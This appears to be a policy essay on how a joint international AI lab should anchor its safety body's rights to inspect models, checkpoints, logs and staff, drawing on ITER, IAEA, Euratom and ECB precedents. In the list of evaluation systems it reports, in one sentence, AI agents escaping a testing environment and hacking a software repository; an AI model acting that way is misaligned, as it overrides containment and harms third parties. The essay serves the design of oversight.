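# Where to Write an AI Safety Body's Access Rights: Founding Treaty, Council Regulations or Management Directives

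## The joint lab, its safety body and the three levels of rules

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Private companies, most of them American or Chinese, build nearly all of them. Several research groups have proposed that states instead pool their money, computers and researchers to develop such models in one joint lab. The lab would need a safety body, a unit inside the lab that examines its models and training for danger and reports independently of management. The safety body would need access rights, which are legal entitlements to see and test models and training runs and to question staff.

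A drafter can write an access right into the treaty that founds the lab, a rule that the member states adopt later, or an instruction from the lab's head. A different party controls each text and can change it. No known treaty founds a joint AI lab, so most of the experience with such rights comes from inspectors and auditors in other fields, mainly nuclear safeguards, chemical weapons, finance and the institutions of the European Union.

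### Who has proposed a joint lab

The argument for a joint lab is partly about danger and partly about money. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* argues that misuse of powerful AI and loss of human control over it can cross borders, so governments may be unable to protect their citizens unless they cooperate. Some advocates point to the price of computing power, which mid-sized economies may be unable to pay alone.

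Four papers outline how states might run such a lab. *A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025), from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, looks for precedents in Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous pathogens. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes an EU joint undertaking with a board of national political representatives, votes partly weighted by investment, an executive director with autonomy in daily business, and two independent expert boards with audit tasks. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) uses the satellite organisation Intelsat as its model. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, and most questions would need a simple majority, while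 major ones, including treaty amendments, would need two-thirds. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with real AI capacity but too little to reach the frontier alone. The memo combines oversight by member states with operational autonomy for appointed leaders, but sets no voting rules.

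These plans give little detail on access. Forethought names no internal safety body. Petropoulos and colleagues come closer, since their expert boards would audit the lab, but in describing those boards they list no models, logs or employees that an auditor may demand to see. They write that outside experts must have "sufficient visibility" into the lab's activities.

On 21 September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They called on companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, with "sufficient access" for qualified evaluators. They called on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and on UN member states to explore creating an international institution that could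 set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. They did not specify how much access is sufficient or who decides.

The statement binds nobody and creates no agency, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out, and the United States, China and Britain were not among the first signatories. The leaders did not openly ask for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, although several heads of AI companies had done so days before. The kind of institution the leaders described would oversee other people's models without building any, so the call is evidence of interest in verification but only weak evidence of interest in a joint lab.

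The nearest thing to an actual project is the European Frontier AI Initiative, which France, Germany and the European Commission planned to launch in the first quarter of 2026. The Centre for Future Generations described it as the best-funded non-profit AI initiative in the world. Supporters of a "CERN for AI", named after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, have been less impressed with what the Commission offers under that name. In *The European Commission is playing with words*, Irgens and Hoos accuse the Commission of borrowing the label and diluting its meaning. They want a coalition of EU members and like-minded countries to build an actual CERN for AI.

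### A lab with twelve member states

Suppose twelve states found a joint lab. Each has one vote in the Council, the lab's governing organ, so seven votes make a simple majority. CERN has a similar system, in which each member state has one vote and the council decides by simple majority, as Chatham House notes in an essay on whether the CERN model would suit AI. The Council appoints a Director-General, who heads the management, directs the staff and controls the computers. Petropoulos and colleagues recommend a similar split, modelled on the European Space Agency, between a council that sets strategy and a director general who runs operations. The safety body works inside the lab and reports to the Council without going through the Director-General.

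Assuming equal votes is a simplification. Under Forethought's scheme, one state could decide any question that the treaty did not class as major, so a drafter working with weighted votes would first have to ask whether access to models counts as major.

To judge whether a model is dangerous, the safety body has to be able to reach the following:

- Model weights and checkpoints. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model behaves; a checkpoint is a copy of them saved partway through training. With the weights in hand, examiners can study the model's internal workings, or retrain a copy to find out whether its refusals conceal an ability. Through a chat window they get only answers.
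- Training logs, which record what data went in, what behaviour earned a reward and what went wrong. The finished model may give no sign that engineers restarted a run twice after something odd.
- Evaluation systems: the tests, the software that runs them, and the closed computing environments in which models take them. These can fail badly. The Straits Times recounts OpenAI's disclosure that in July 2026 its AI agents escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI software.
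- Unreleased internal models. A lab can use a model for its own research long before release, or never release it. If the access right begins at deployment, the safety body may never see that model.
- Staff. Engineers know what the logs leave out, and they are more likely to mention it when their manager is not in the room.

Chatham House drew up a similar list for an international institute that would study private companies' models: privileged access to the models, the training data and other material on their design and operation. Such an institute would have to bargain with companies for all of it. The joint lab already owns everything on the list, so the safety body's access to a checkpoint depends on the lab's own Council and Director-General.

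### The three levels of rules

The founding treaty is the agreement between states that creates the lab and binds its organs. Council regulations rank below the treaty and are binding rules that the Council adopts under powers in it. Management directives, the Director-General's internal instructions, rank lowest. Lawyers would call the lower two levels secondary rules. An access right could be split across all three levels.

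| Level | Who makes it | How it changes | What it might contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding treaty | The member states, by signing and ratifying | By amendment, commonly with a new round of ratification | The safety body may test any model that the lab trains |
| Council regulation | The Council, by vote | By another vote of the Council | Security clearance for examiners; the deadline for answering a request |
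| Management directive | The Director-General | By a new directive, on the same day if need be | Which account, which server room, which engineer on call |

A council regulation has to comply with the treaty, and a management directive has to comply with both. A lower rule that contradicts a higher one is invalid, but someone needs the power to declare it invalid.

Even with the treaty sentence in the table, the Director-General could issue a directive under which an experimental system counts as "research code" until a programme head declares it a model. If the safety body then asked for a checkpoint, the system administrator, who takes instructions from the Director-General, would cite the directive and refuse. The safety body's lawyer could cite the treaty, and might well be right, but the account would stay locked. The safety body could complain to the Council, but a majority there might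 be content with the directive, or might have suggested it.

In most states the lawyer could go to court, but an international organisation generally has no court with power over its organs unless its founders provide for one or accept the jurisdiction of an existing one. The treaty therefore has to give some person or tribunal interpretive authority, the power to make binding decisions about what a text means. Otherwise the Council, the Director-General and the safety body each interpret the treaty for themselves, and in practice whoever controls the passwords decides which interpretation is followed.

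Secondary rules probably narrow the safety body's treaty rights more often than they plainly contradict them. Treaties are short and labs are complicated, so somebody has to write rules on clearance, notice, storage and queues for computing time, and nearly any of these can pass for honest implementation. For example, a rule that gives management thirty days to answer a request does not contradict a right to test any model, but if a training run lasts twenty-five days, the safety body cannot examine or stop it while it is going on. Narrowing therefore has to mean any act that reduces the safety body's access, even if the wording of the right stays the same.

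### Why the safety body should expect narrowing

No joint AI lab has yet been run by a Council and a Director-General, so the case for expecting trouble rests on incentives. The first is money. Petropoulos and colleagues put the cost of their lab at €30–35 billion over the first three years, or about €30 million a day. If twelve members split that equally, a month-long halt of the whole lab would cost each of them some €70–80 million. This is a crude average, and halting one model would not idle everything, but it gives the order of magnitude of the cost a finance minister would hear about.

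A government may join the lab because it fears falling behind in the AI race, and Abecassis and colleagues warn that latecomers risk lasting strategic weakness. They project that the cost of a leading training run will rise from about $500 million in 2025 to $6.6 billion by 2028, though they advise caution with such figures. A Council that has paid for a run of that size will want the model delivered on time.

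The Director-General, who writes the directives, has a narrower problem. Under Petropoulos and colleagues' plan, the member states' board appoints the executive director, can replace the director, and receives a quarterly report from the leadership. If the safety body stops a training run, that report will show a missed target but not any accident this prevented. Even a Director-General who takes the danger seriously will therefore come under pressure to treat inspections as delays and keep them short.

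Both also have influence over the body that might stop them. The same plan shows how easily this happens, even when the designers want independence. The member states' board would choose the first members of both expert boards. The lab's leadership would write the safety framework together with the expert board that later audits its implementation, and the member states' board would approve the result. The other expert board's audits would concentrate on "the most strategic matters" and leave day-to-day processes alone. Petropoulos and colleagues draw these lines to keep politics and bureaucracy out of daily research, which is a reasonable aim, and they cite the US Environmental Protection Agency and the European Innovation Council as places where political interference did harm. But somebody has to decide whether a restarted training run is a strategic matter or a day-to-day process, and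 an executive director with full autonomy over daily decisions is well placed to do so.

All of this can happen in good faith, and some limits on access are right. Abecassis and colleagues observe that frontier developers protect their work mainly through trade secrets, because a patent would disclose the technique and disclosure can't be undone. Chatham House reports a related security concern, that effective testing may require the ability to copy a model and each extra copy could be stolen. In a laboratory for dangerous pathogens, which CIGI uses as its comparison, keeping people out is itself a safety measure. Inspection also costs money, since it uses computing time and engineers' hours that would otherwise go to research.

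A sound security measure can accidentally shut out the safety body. To prevent the United States from seizing the system, Forethought proposes encrypting the model weights, giving a part to each founding member, and allowing decryption only when two-thirds of the founding members agree. As written, the rule would also require safety examiners to get that two-thirds consent before they could open the weights. A drafter who wanted both this security and safety access would have to include an exception for examiners from the start.

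People justify honest and dishonest restrictions in the same terms, so a Council member learns little from the stated reason for a limit. It is more useful to ask who else has access. Secrecy is a good explanation if nobody can open a checkpoint without two keys and a witness, but a poor one if two hundred engineers can open it and five examiners with the same clearance cannot.

Member states also have some incentive to support a strong safety body. Forethought expects the members of a coalition to demand checks and balances because each fears losing power to the others, and it sees great value in being able to halt development, if only briefly. A state with one vote in twelve and few of its own engineers at the lab may see the safety body as its best source of information about what the lab is doing. That interest is probably strongest while the states are negotiating the treaty, before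 they have spent the money or know whose favourite project the safety body will want to stop.

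## What each level of rule protects and what it costs

The best argument for writing access rights into the founding treaty is that this fixes them while the member states still want strong checks. Once the treaty is in force, a government that changes its mind can weaken the rights only if other governments, and commonly their parliaments, agree. A simple majority of the Council, such as seven members out of twelve, can't remove them out of irritation at the next meeting.

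Mistakes in a founding treaty are hard to correct. If the negotiators describe access badly, the safety body may have to work under that description for decades. Any limit on access they write into the treaty is as hard to remove as the right of access itself.

### ITER's two overseers

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, is the existing organisation most similar in structure to a joint lab. Seven parties pay for it: China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia, the United States and Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. They run it through a Council and a Director-General. The agreement they signed in November 2006 creates two independent overseers (the text accompanies the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement*, 2006).

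Article 17 sets up a Financial Audit Board with one member from each party. The Council appoints the members for three years, on the parties' recommendation, and may extend their term once. They must not take instructions from anyone, and they report only to the Council. They check that income and spending were lawful and within budget and that financial management was sound, and they examine anything else with financial implications. Under Article 18, the Council also appoints a Management Assessor every two years to judge whether the management has been sound. The assessor is independent in the same way as the board members.

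Since both posts are in the treaty, the Council and the Director-General cannot abolish them. The Management Assessor has a right to "full access to personnel, books and records", as far as the assessor thinks appropriate for the task. Article 17 contains no such right for the auditors and refers instead to the Project Resource Management Regulations. The Director-General proposes these regulations and the Council adopts them, so the head of the audited organisation drafts some of the rules for the audit.

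In practice, ITER's auditors seem able to do their work. In their opinion on the 2023 accounts, published in the ITER Organization's financial report, they cite Article 17, the board's own charter and the Project Resource Management Regulations as their authority, and say they obtained reasonable assurance that the underlying transactions were lawful. But everyone at ITER has a reason to want clean accounts, because seven treasuries have to defend the spending at home. The managers of a joint lab have less reason to welcome an examiner who may stop a training run, so a safety body with a mandate but no written right of access would be in a weaker position than ITER's auditors.

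The Management Assessor's clause is better, but it protects the assessor's access more firmly than the scope of the assessment. All seven parties would have to ratify an amendment to delete the words "full access", but the Council decides the scope of each assessment and doesn't have to be unanimous. If the Council asked only for a review of procurement, the assessor would have full access to the procurement files and a weak claim to anything else. A drafter who borrows this clause for a safety body should therefore set the scope in the treaty too, in the same sentence as the access.

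### "All places and data"

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. What its inspectors may see depends on the Agency's agreement with the state concerned, because the opening words of Article XII of the IAEA Statute limit all of the Agency's rights to what is "relevant to the project or arrangement". The Statute otherwise appears to offer inspectors more than most treaties do. Article XII.A.6 gives them access "at all times to all places and data" and to any person whose work involves the safeguarded material or equipment.

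The IAEA's Board of Governors had its Director General use *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153, as the model for negotiating agreements with non-nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Paragraph 76 gives inspectors on routine visits access "only to the strategic points" and to the records that the state keeps. Strategic points are places where instruments and measurements can best follow the flow of nuclear material. The Agency and the state list them in technical annexes called Subsidiary Arrangements, which the two can change without amending the agreement.

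An inspector who wants to look somewhere else has to ask for a special inspection, and the state has to agree to the extra access. If it refuses, the dispute can go to the Board or to arbitrators, although the Board can demand urgent action in the meantime. The model also caps the number of inspector-days a year. For a plant that handles plutonium, or uranium enriched to more than 5 per cent, the maximum is 30 × √E, subject to a minimum. E is the plant's inventory or annual throughput, whichever is greater, in "effective kilograms", a unit that counts highly enriched uranium more heavily than low-enriched uranium. The cap only doubles when the amount of material quadruples, so a plant with 400 effective kilograms may receive up to 600 inspector-days and a plant with 1,600 up to 1,200.

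The states had respectable reasons for limiting access. They were opening civilian industries to foreigners, and under the model agreement inspectors must protect commercial secrets and avoid hampering economic development. The negotiators also didn't break Article XII, because they used a qualification already in the Statute to reduce "all places" to a list of agreed points.

The drawback became clear in Iraq. According to an IAEA account on the Iran Watch website, safeguards had focused mainly on material and activities that states declared, and Iraq ran a clandestine weapons programme despite having a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The Agency could adopt some remedies under its existing agreements but needed new legal authority for others. In May 1997, 26 years after the model agreement, the Board approved a Model Additional Protocol, which states then had to accept one by one. The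 restriction to strategic points was only part of the problem, since inspectors also have to know where to look, but the slow repair suggests that mistakes in rules at this level can take a long time to fix.

Article XII.B also bears directly on a joint lab. It requires the staff of inspectors to examine all operations that the Agency itself conducts, to see whether it obeys its own health and safety measures and keeps its own material out of military use. A founding treaty thus provided for an internal safety body as early as 1956. But it gave the inspectors no right of access to match this responsibility, and under Article VII the Director General appoints and organises them. XII.B also provides no reporting line that bypasses the Director General. A joint lab that copied this arrangement would have examiners whose careers depend on the person they examine.

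Clear wording alone cannot secure access to a site that someone else controls. In June 2026, days after Iran and the United States signed a memorandum of understanding, an Iranian deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to admit inspectors, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The head of the IAEA replied that complying with the agreement required access. A joint lab has an advantage because the organisation bound by the treaty owns the lab's servers and buildings. The lab also employs its own system administrators, and the treaty could directly require them to comply with access requests.

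### The auditors and the European Central Bank

The European Court of Auditors examines how EU institutions spend public money, but its mandate at the European Central Bank (ECB) is much narrower. Article 27 of the bank's statute, which is a protocol to the EU treaties, restricts the auditors to examining "the operational efficiency of the management".

This phrase widened the audit when negotiators settled on it in 1991. A British delegate had objected that outside accountants would check only whether the books were accurate and the transactions legal, while the public would also want to know whether the money was well spent. The others agreed to an audit by the Court of Auditors, as long as it stayed away from monetary policy. In 2014 the ECB took over supervising the euro area's large banks, a task the negotiators had not been discussing. EU lawmakers told the auditors to take the new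 task into account, but did so in a regulation, which ranks below the statute and so could not remove the limit.

The two institutions soon disagreed about documents. Bloomberg's *EU Auditors Up Ante in Fight With ECB Over Document Access* (2019) reported that the auditors cited three occasions on which the bank had denied them crucial papers. Their statement *European Central Bank must allow full scrutiny of banking supervision* records that in January 2019 they complained to the European Parliament that the bank's position prevented them from doing their work properly and that talks had made little progress. Their president insisted that they did not want to audit monetary policy. Public Finance Focus' *EU auditors demand access to European Central Bank documents* reported that they asked the EU's legislators for support and, if needed, a change in the regulations, so that they could see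 any papers they themselves considered necessary.

Seven months later the two institutions agreed on a memorandum of understanding. The European Central Bank's *ECB and ECA agree Memorandum of Understanding* (2019) announced that the auditors could obtain all the documents they needed to audit the ECB's banking supervision, but could see sensitive data about individual banks only in a controlled environment on the ECB's premises. The auditors' *Banking supervision in the EU* refers to a guarantee of full access to the necessary information.

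This repair was quick and sensible, and it needed no parliamentary ratification. But the memorandum covers only banking supervision and follows the auditors' existing mandate, so Article 27 still applies. Under the announcements, it could still be disputed who decides what the auditors need. The auditors had wanted to decide this themselves, as ITER's Management Assessor can under a short provision in Article 18.

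If limits on access were set in lower rules, the Council could lift them easily, but it could also extend them just as easily. It is better to state the largest permissible limit in the treaty and let the Council reduce it by regulation. For example, the treaty could allow the lab to confine examiners to a secure room on its premises when they handle model weights. The Council could then drop that requirement for small models, but it could not keep examiners away from the weights altogether.

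### Council regulations and the Euratom model

A treaty cannot sensibly contain file formats, deadlines for monthly reports or the definition of a storage area. These belong in council regulations, which the member states can revise without ratification. Euratom has worked this way for decades.

Article 81 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) gives European Commission inspectors access at all times to all places and data, and to all persons who deal with safeguarded material in their work. The wording is almost the same as in the IAEA Statute. Most of the detail is set outside the treaty. The Commission defines the required records in a regulation, which the Council of the EU, made up of national ministers, approves under Article 79, as quoted in a Commission document published by the Austrian Parliament.

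The current version is the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025), which runs to 131 pages with its annexes. Under it, a nuclear installation legally exists from the planning stage. Operators of the larger types must send a preliminary declaration as soon as the main design choices are clear, and a complete one at least 200 days before the first nuclear material arrives. Similar rules could require a joint AI lab to declare a training run once its engineers have settled the model's size and data sources, well before training starts. The 2025 regulation also includes electronic reporting rules that no negotiator could have written in 1957, and Article 81 did not have to change to allow them.

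Two further layers are below the regulation: decisions for individual installations, and guidelines. For each large installation, the Commission adopts a decision that fixes, among other things, where inspectors take measurements and how often the operator counts its stock. It consults the operator and the member state closely beforehand. The Commission may also amend the guidelines, but notes from the Council of the EU make clear that the regulation prevails if the guidelines diverge from it.

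The middle level, however, is slower to change than it looks. The previous regulation dated from 2005, and by 2022 a formal evaluation had found that it was becoming less effective, mostly because technology and the nuclear sector had changed, according to the Commission's proposal on the EU Monitor website. The Commission proposed a replacement in December 2023, the Council approved the draft in February 2025, and the regulation took effect on 6 July 2025 (European Commission, 2025). According to the list of rules from VATESI, Lithuania's nuclear safety inspectorate, many of the old annexes remain in force until 16 October 2028, which is six years after the evaluation. Twelve governments with one laboratory could move faster than 27 governments with a whole industry, but a regulation may not keep pace with AI research even if nobody has to ratify it.

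A bigger difference is who writes the rules. The Commission employs the Euratom inspectors, drafts the regulation and decides the details for each site. National ministers can withhold approval if they think the regulation is too demanding. In the joint lab, the Council and the Director-General would write the rules, and both have reasons to keep inspections short. Euratom is therefore good evidence that a stable right can be separated from changing details, but it gives little reason to expect that the joint lab's details would suit inspectors. A treaty that copied the Euratom model faithfully would let the safety body draft the access regulation and leave the Council to approve it or send it back.

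### Founding acts and protocols that blur the levels

An EU joint undertaking, the form Petropoulos and colleagues chose for their lab, does not fit the three levels neatly. The Council of the EU creates one without a new treaty, normally by a regulation, and can later amend that regulation on a proposal from the Commission, without ratification in national parliaments. Even if the drafter puts an access right in Article 1 and calls it fundamental, it is still a provision of a Council regulation.

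A Council decision under the Euratom Treaty set up the joint undertaking through which Euratom supplies its share of ITER. The decision now has articles numbered 5a, 5aa and 5b between Articles 5 and 6, because EU lawmakers use such numbers for text they insert later. These additions deal with financial interests and a mid-term review, but ministers could amend the decision in the same way to remove a sentence about access.

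This form still offers the safety body some protection. The joint undertaking's governing board cannot amend the founding act, although many of the same governments are represented on the board and in the Council of the EU, which can. The EU treaties rank above the act, and the Court of Justice can hear disputes, so the founders don't have to create a court. Countries outside the EU might pay for the lab and sit on its board, yet have no vote in the Council when it rewrites the access article.

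CIGI's *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* proposes the opposite approach, in which states first agree on a general convention and add protocols on particular subjects later. This lets governments start sooner, because they can agree on broad aims while still arguing about the rest. But each protocol is itself a treaty, so its details are as hard to change as the convention's.

The method has a serious flaw for access to a single lab, because a state can join the convention and decline the protocol. Suppose seven of the twelve members accept an access protocol and five do not. All twelve own every model in common, and a checkpoint cannot be divided into a part that examiners may open and a part that they may not. Members would also be negotiating access later, when their interest in strong checks has probably faded. The basic right of access should therefore be in the convention.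 A protocol might suit something that members do separately, such as running copies of a finished model in their own national data centres.

### Directives and voluntary commitments

A management directive can take effect immediately, which suits routine needs, such as examiners' logins, that should not require a Council meeting. The Director-General can also grant the safety body more access than the treaty requires, such as a standing view of the training logs, while diplomats are still debating. In a given year, a cooperative Director-General may help examiners more than an excellent treaty article. But the next Director-General, or the same one under pressure, can withdraw all of this access with another directive.

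Britain's AI Security Institute has had a similar experience with voluntary access. The institute, which the British government set up in 2023, tests unreleased models from American companies with their consent. In September 2026 the Trump administration told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their models until US authorities had judged them secure, according to a Bloomberg story on NDTV Profit. The administration reversed the decision the next month, as Rozen reported for Reuters on 11 October, citing the Telegraph. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the next day that the institute would be able to test the newest models again.

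Narayan, who had lobbied for the reversal, credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he said one had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" when relying on someone else's technology. As Rozen describes it, the change allows developers to share their models with the institute but does not require them to. Bloomberg had also reported that Anthropic did not share the latest version of its Mythos model with the institute or explain why.

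The comparison with a joint lab is imperfect because the institute is an outside body in another country, and the pressure came from a government that was neither the tester nor the developer. The institute also regained access within weeks, faster than any treaty amendment could have restored it. But it had no legal text to cite during those weeks and regained access through diplomacy. A safety body that relied on directives would be in the same position whenever a powerful member state pressed the Director-General to restrict its access.

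A company can also withdraw its own promise. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets safety conditions for developing its models, and dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change is defensible, since a pause by one company may hand the lead to a less careful one. The pledge gave no outsider a right of access, but Anthropic could rewrite it when competition made it hard to keep, and management could do the same with a directive.

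### Four questions for placing a right

Most access rights need text at more than one level, so a drafter has to decide which parts of each right belong where. For each part, the drafter can help settle this by asking who would gain from narrowing it, how quickly its wording will become outdated, whether anyone can apply it without further rules, and how much harm a month without it would do. Access to checkpoints during training is a good test case because the answers favor different levels.

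A checkpoint from the middle of a training run may give examiners their first solid reason to stop it. The Council and the Director-General, who write the secondary rules, would therefore both gain from narrowing the access right to allow only late or partial access, which is a strong reason to put the core of the right in the treaty. The Council and the Director-General gain far less from changing which storage system holds the checkpoint copies, as long as examiners can still reach them.

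Technical terms in a treaty can become outdated quickly. The Euratom regulation needed replacing within two decades, even though nuclear plants stand for much of a lifetime, and AI training changes faster than the nuclear industry. Even the word "checkpoint" assumes that engineers train one model in one run and save copies along the way. It could fit badly if the lab trained several models with shared parts, or kept updating a model after putting it to use. The treaty should therefore refer to any saved state of a model from which the lab could run it or continue its training. A regulation can list current file types as examples, provided that the list does not limit the treaty's definition.

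**Can anyone apply it without further rules?** ITER's Management Assessor can ask for a file under Article 18 alone. The IAEA's model agreement instead sets a default for when rules are missing. Until the Subsidiary Arrangements specify the strategic points, inspectors checking a state's initial report may go to any location where the report indicates nuclear material, so a delay gives them more access. A lab treaty could likewise let the safety body open any checkpoint on request until the Council adopts a schedule. A Council that finds this burdensome would then have a reason to finish the regulation. Without such a default, it could block access by leaving the draft in committee.

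The harm done by a month without access depends partly on whether the records will still exist afterwards. ITER's auditors could receive the annual accounts a month late and lose little, because the ledgers would still be there. But an AI safety body that lost access to checkpoints for a month could miss a whole training run. The loss may also be permanent, since engineers often delete old checkpoints to free storage. The right of access therefore needs to come with a duty to keep checkpoints. The Euratom regulation, for example, requires operators to retain their records for as long as the nuclear material is on site and for at least five years afterwards.

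A rough calculation suggests that storing checkpoints for five years would add little to the costs of a lab that spends about €30 million a day. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. One copy a day over a twenty-five-day run makes 50 terabytes, or several times as much if the lab also keeps the extra data needed to resume training. Protecting the copies from theft would probably cost more than storing them.

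The answers lead to this division:

| Part of the right | Level | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The safety body may obtain and test any saved state from which the lab could run a model or continue its training | Founding treaty | The authors of the lower rules gain from narrowing it |
| The lab must keep saved states for a minimum period, and requests are valid before any schedule exists | Founding treaty | A deleted checkpoint cannot be examined later |
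| Delivery times, secure rooms, clearance, current file types | Council regulation | The detail will age within a few years |
| User accounts, storage locations, the engineer on call | Management directive | The detail may change from week to week |

It is harder to decide which level of rule should set how often the lab saves a checkpoint. If the Council set this by regulation, it could require only one copy at the end of each run, which would leave the safety body with almost nothing to examine. A fixed number in the treaty, such as one copy a day, might make no sense after training methods change. The treaty could instead entitle the safety body to every checkpoint that the engineers save for their own use. Engineers save checkpoints to avoid restarting an expensive run from the beginning after a computer fails, so a Director-General who cut the number to frustrate examiners would put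 the lab's own work at risk.

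## Setting the vote needed to change access rights

The harder the founding treaty is to amend, the better it protects an access right. If seven of the twelve members could amend the treaty at an ordinary Council meeting, a right to open checkpoints would be no safer there than in a Council regulation. If all twelve had to agree and then ratify the amendment, the right would be far safer, but adding a right the treaty had left out would be just as hard as removing one.

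### The parts of an amendment rule

An amendment rule must specify who may propose a change, what vote is needed to adopt it, whether states must then ratify it at home, and whether it binds a state that disagreed.

Restricting who may propose changes to access rights can protect inspectors. Under Article XVIII of the IAEA Statute, reprinted in the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974), East Germany's law gazette, any member may propose an amendment, and the Director General sends the text to all members at least ninety days before the General Conference considers it. Article 85 of the Euratom Treaty is more restrictive. It lets the Council of the EU adapt the procedures for applying safeguards when new circumstances require it, but only unanimously and on a proposal from the Commission. Because the Commission employs the inspectors, the Council can't start to narrow inspection unless the inspectors'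 own employer proposes it. If a joint lab's safety body drafts the access regulation, the treaty could likewise give that body the sole right to propose later changes to the access rules.

The drafter has to say whether the adopting vote is a fraction of all members or only of those present. Under the IAEA Statute, the General Conference approves amendments by two-thirds of the members "present and voting". The Convention on Nuclear Safety, in a text published by the Czech Chamber of Deputies, requires the amending conference to seek consensus and, failing that, to adopt amendments by two-thirds of all the parties. If only seven members of a twelve-member Council attend, five of them make two-thirds of those present, whereas two-thirds of all members is always eight. An access clause should count all members, because otherwise a majority could wait for a thinly attended meeting to change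 the access rights.

Ratification adds a second round of decisions in national capitals. An IAEA amendment comes into force for every member, including those that opposed it, once two-thirds of members have accepted it under their own constitutional processes. A state that is unwilling to accept an amendment may leave the Agency. A 1957 US law, as given in Justia's *2018 US Code* (2018), refers to the amendment procedure and provides for "orderly termination" of American participation. In the constitution of the International Refugee Organization, a UN agency of the late 1940s, amendments that create new obligations bind only the members that accept them, according to the copy on Papers Past, a New Zealand archive. Like an optional protocol, that rule would work badly in a joint lab because all the members share the same checkpoints.

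Some treaties have one procedure for changing principles and an easier one for changing details. CERN's member states must all accept an amendment to the CERN Convention, but the CERN Council can amend the annexed Financial Protocol by a two-thirds vote of all member states, provided the change does not conflict with the Convention. Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention similarly makes administrative or technical changes easier to approve than amendments, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) points out.

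| Treaty | Ordinary amendment | Easier track |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA Statute, Article XVIII | Two-thirds of members present and voting, then acceptance by two-thirds of all members | None |
| CERN Convention | Acceptance by every member state | The Council can amend the Financial Protocol by two-thirds of all member states |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article XV | A majority of all parties with no vote against, then ratification by every state that voted in favour | A technical change to an annex passes if the Executive Council recommends it and no party objects within 90 days; after an objection, the conference of all parties decides |
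| Euratom Treaty, Article 85 | Ratification by every member state | The Council of the EU can adapt safeguards procedures unanimously, on the Commission's proposal |

Putting access rights on the easier track can do a lot of harm. If the joint lab put them in an annex like CERN's Financial Protocol, eight members could rewrite them without any parliament's approval. The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention saw this danger, and in Article XV they kept the rules on challenge inspections off the technical track. These are short-notice inspections that one party can demand on another's territory. The rules are in an annex and full of technical detail, but the parties can change them only by full amendment.

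### The odds with twelve members

A simple model shows roughly how much each extra vote matters. Suppose each of the twelve members favours a proposed change with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the change needs *m* votes. The chance that it passes is the sum over *k* from *m* to 12 of C(12, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(12 − *k*), where C(12, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of twelve.

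| Votes required | Blocking minority | Passes if *p* = 0.5 | Passes if *p* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | 38.7% | 88.2% |
| 8 | 5 | 19.4% | 72.4% |
| 9 | 4 | 7.3% | 49.3% |
| 12 | 1 | 0.02% | 1.4% |

If each member is equally likely to vote for or against a proposal, each of the first two votes added to the threshold cuts the chance of passing by half or more. A nine-vote rule gives strong protection in this case, but much weaker protection against a popular proposal. If a missed deadline or a bad budget year raises the typical member's chance of voting yes from 0.5 to 0.7, the chance of getting nine votes rises from one in fourteen to about one in two.

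Supporters of a narrower right can also try again. If they put the same proposal every year for ten years to a Council that needs nine votes to pass it, and each member decided afresh each year with *p* at 0.5, the chance of at least one success would be about 53 per cent. This overstates the danger, because a government's past position influences its later ones, but a blocking minority still has to hold every year, since one success is enough to narrow the right. Under a unanimity rule, the chance over ten years is still only about a quarter of one per cent.

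The weakest assumption is that governments vote independently. They vote with their allies, neighbours and chip suppliers. Suppose the twelve members form three blocs of four, and each bloc votes as one with probability 0.5 of supporting a change. The only possible totals are 0, 4, 8 and 12. A change that needs seven votes passes half the time, and so does one that needs eight, so moving from a simple majority to two-thirds doesn't make the change any harder to pass. A nine-vote rule requires all three blocs, as unanimity does, so under either rule the change passes 12.5 per cent of the time, about 500 times the figure for unanimity in the table. Before settling on a number, the drafter should therefore list the likely blocs and check that the largest one can't reach it with one or two allies.

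Weighted voting makes it easier for one state to control changes to access rights. Forethought's plan would give the United States 52 per cent of the votes, so it could block any change that needs a two-thirds majority, and could pass one with partners holding about 15 per cent more. A drafter who has to accept weighted voting could also require a minimum number of states to approve changes to access.

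These figures are the same for good and bad changes, so a proposal to let examiners interview contractors as well as employees has the same odds as a proposal to stop them interviewing anyone. Under a unanimity rule, even an extension that each member has a 70% chance of supporting fails almost 99 times in 100.

### Two amendments that have waited since 1999

On 1 October 1999, the IAEA's General Conference approved two amendments to the Agency's Statute. One would change the composition of the Board of Governors, and the other would replace annual budgets with two-year ones. Neither was in force when the IAEA wrote its page on Statute amendments.

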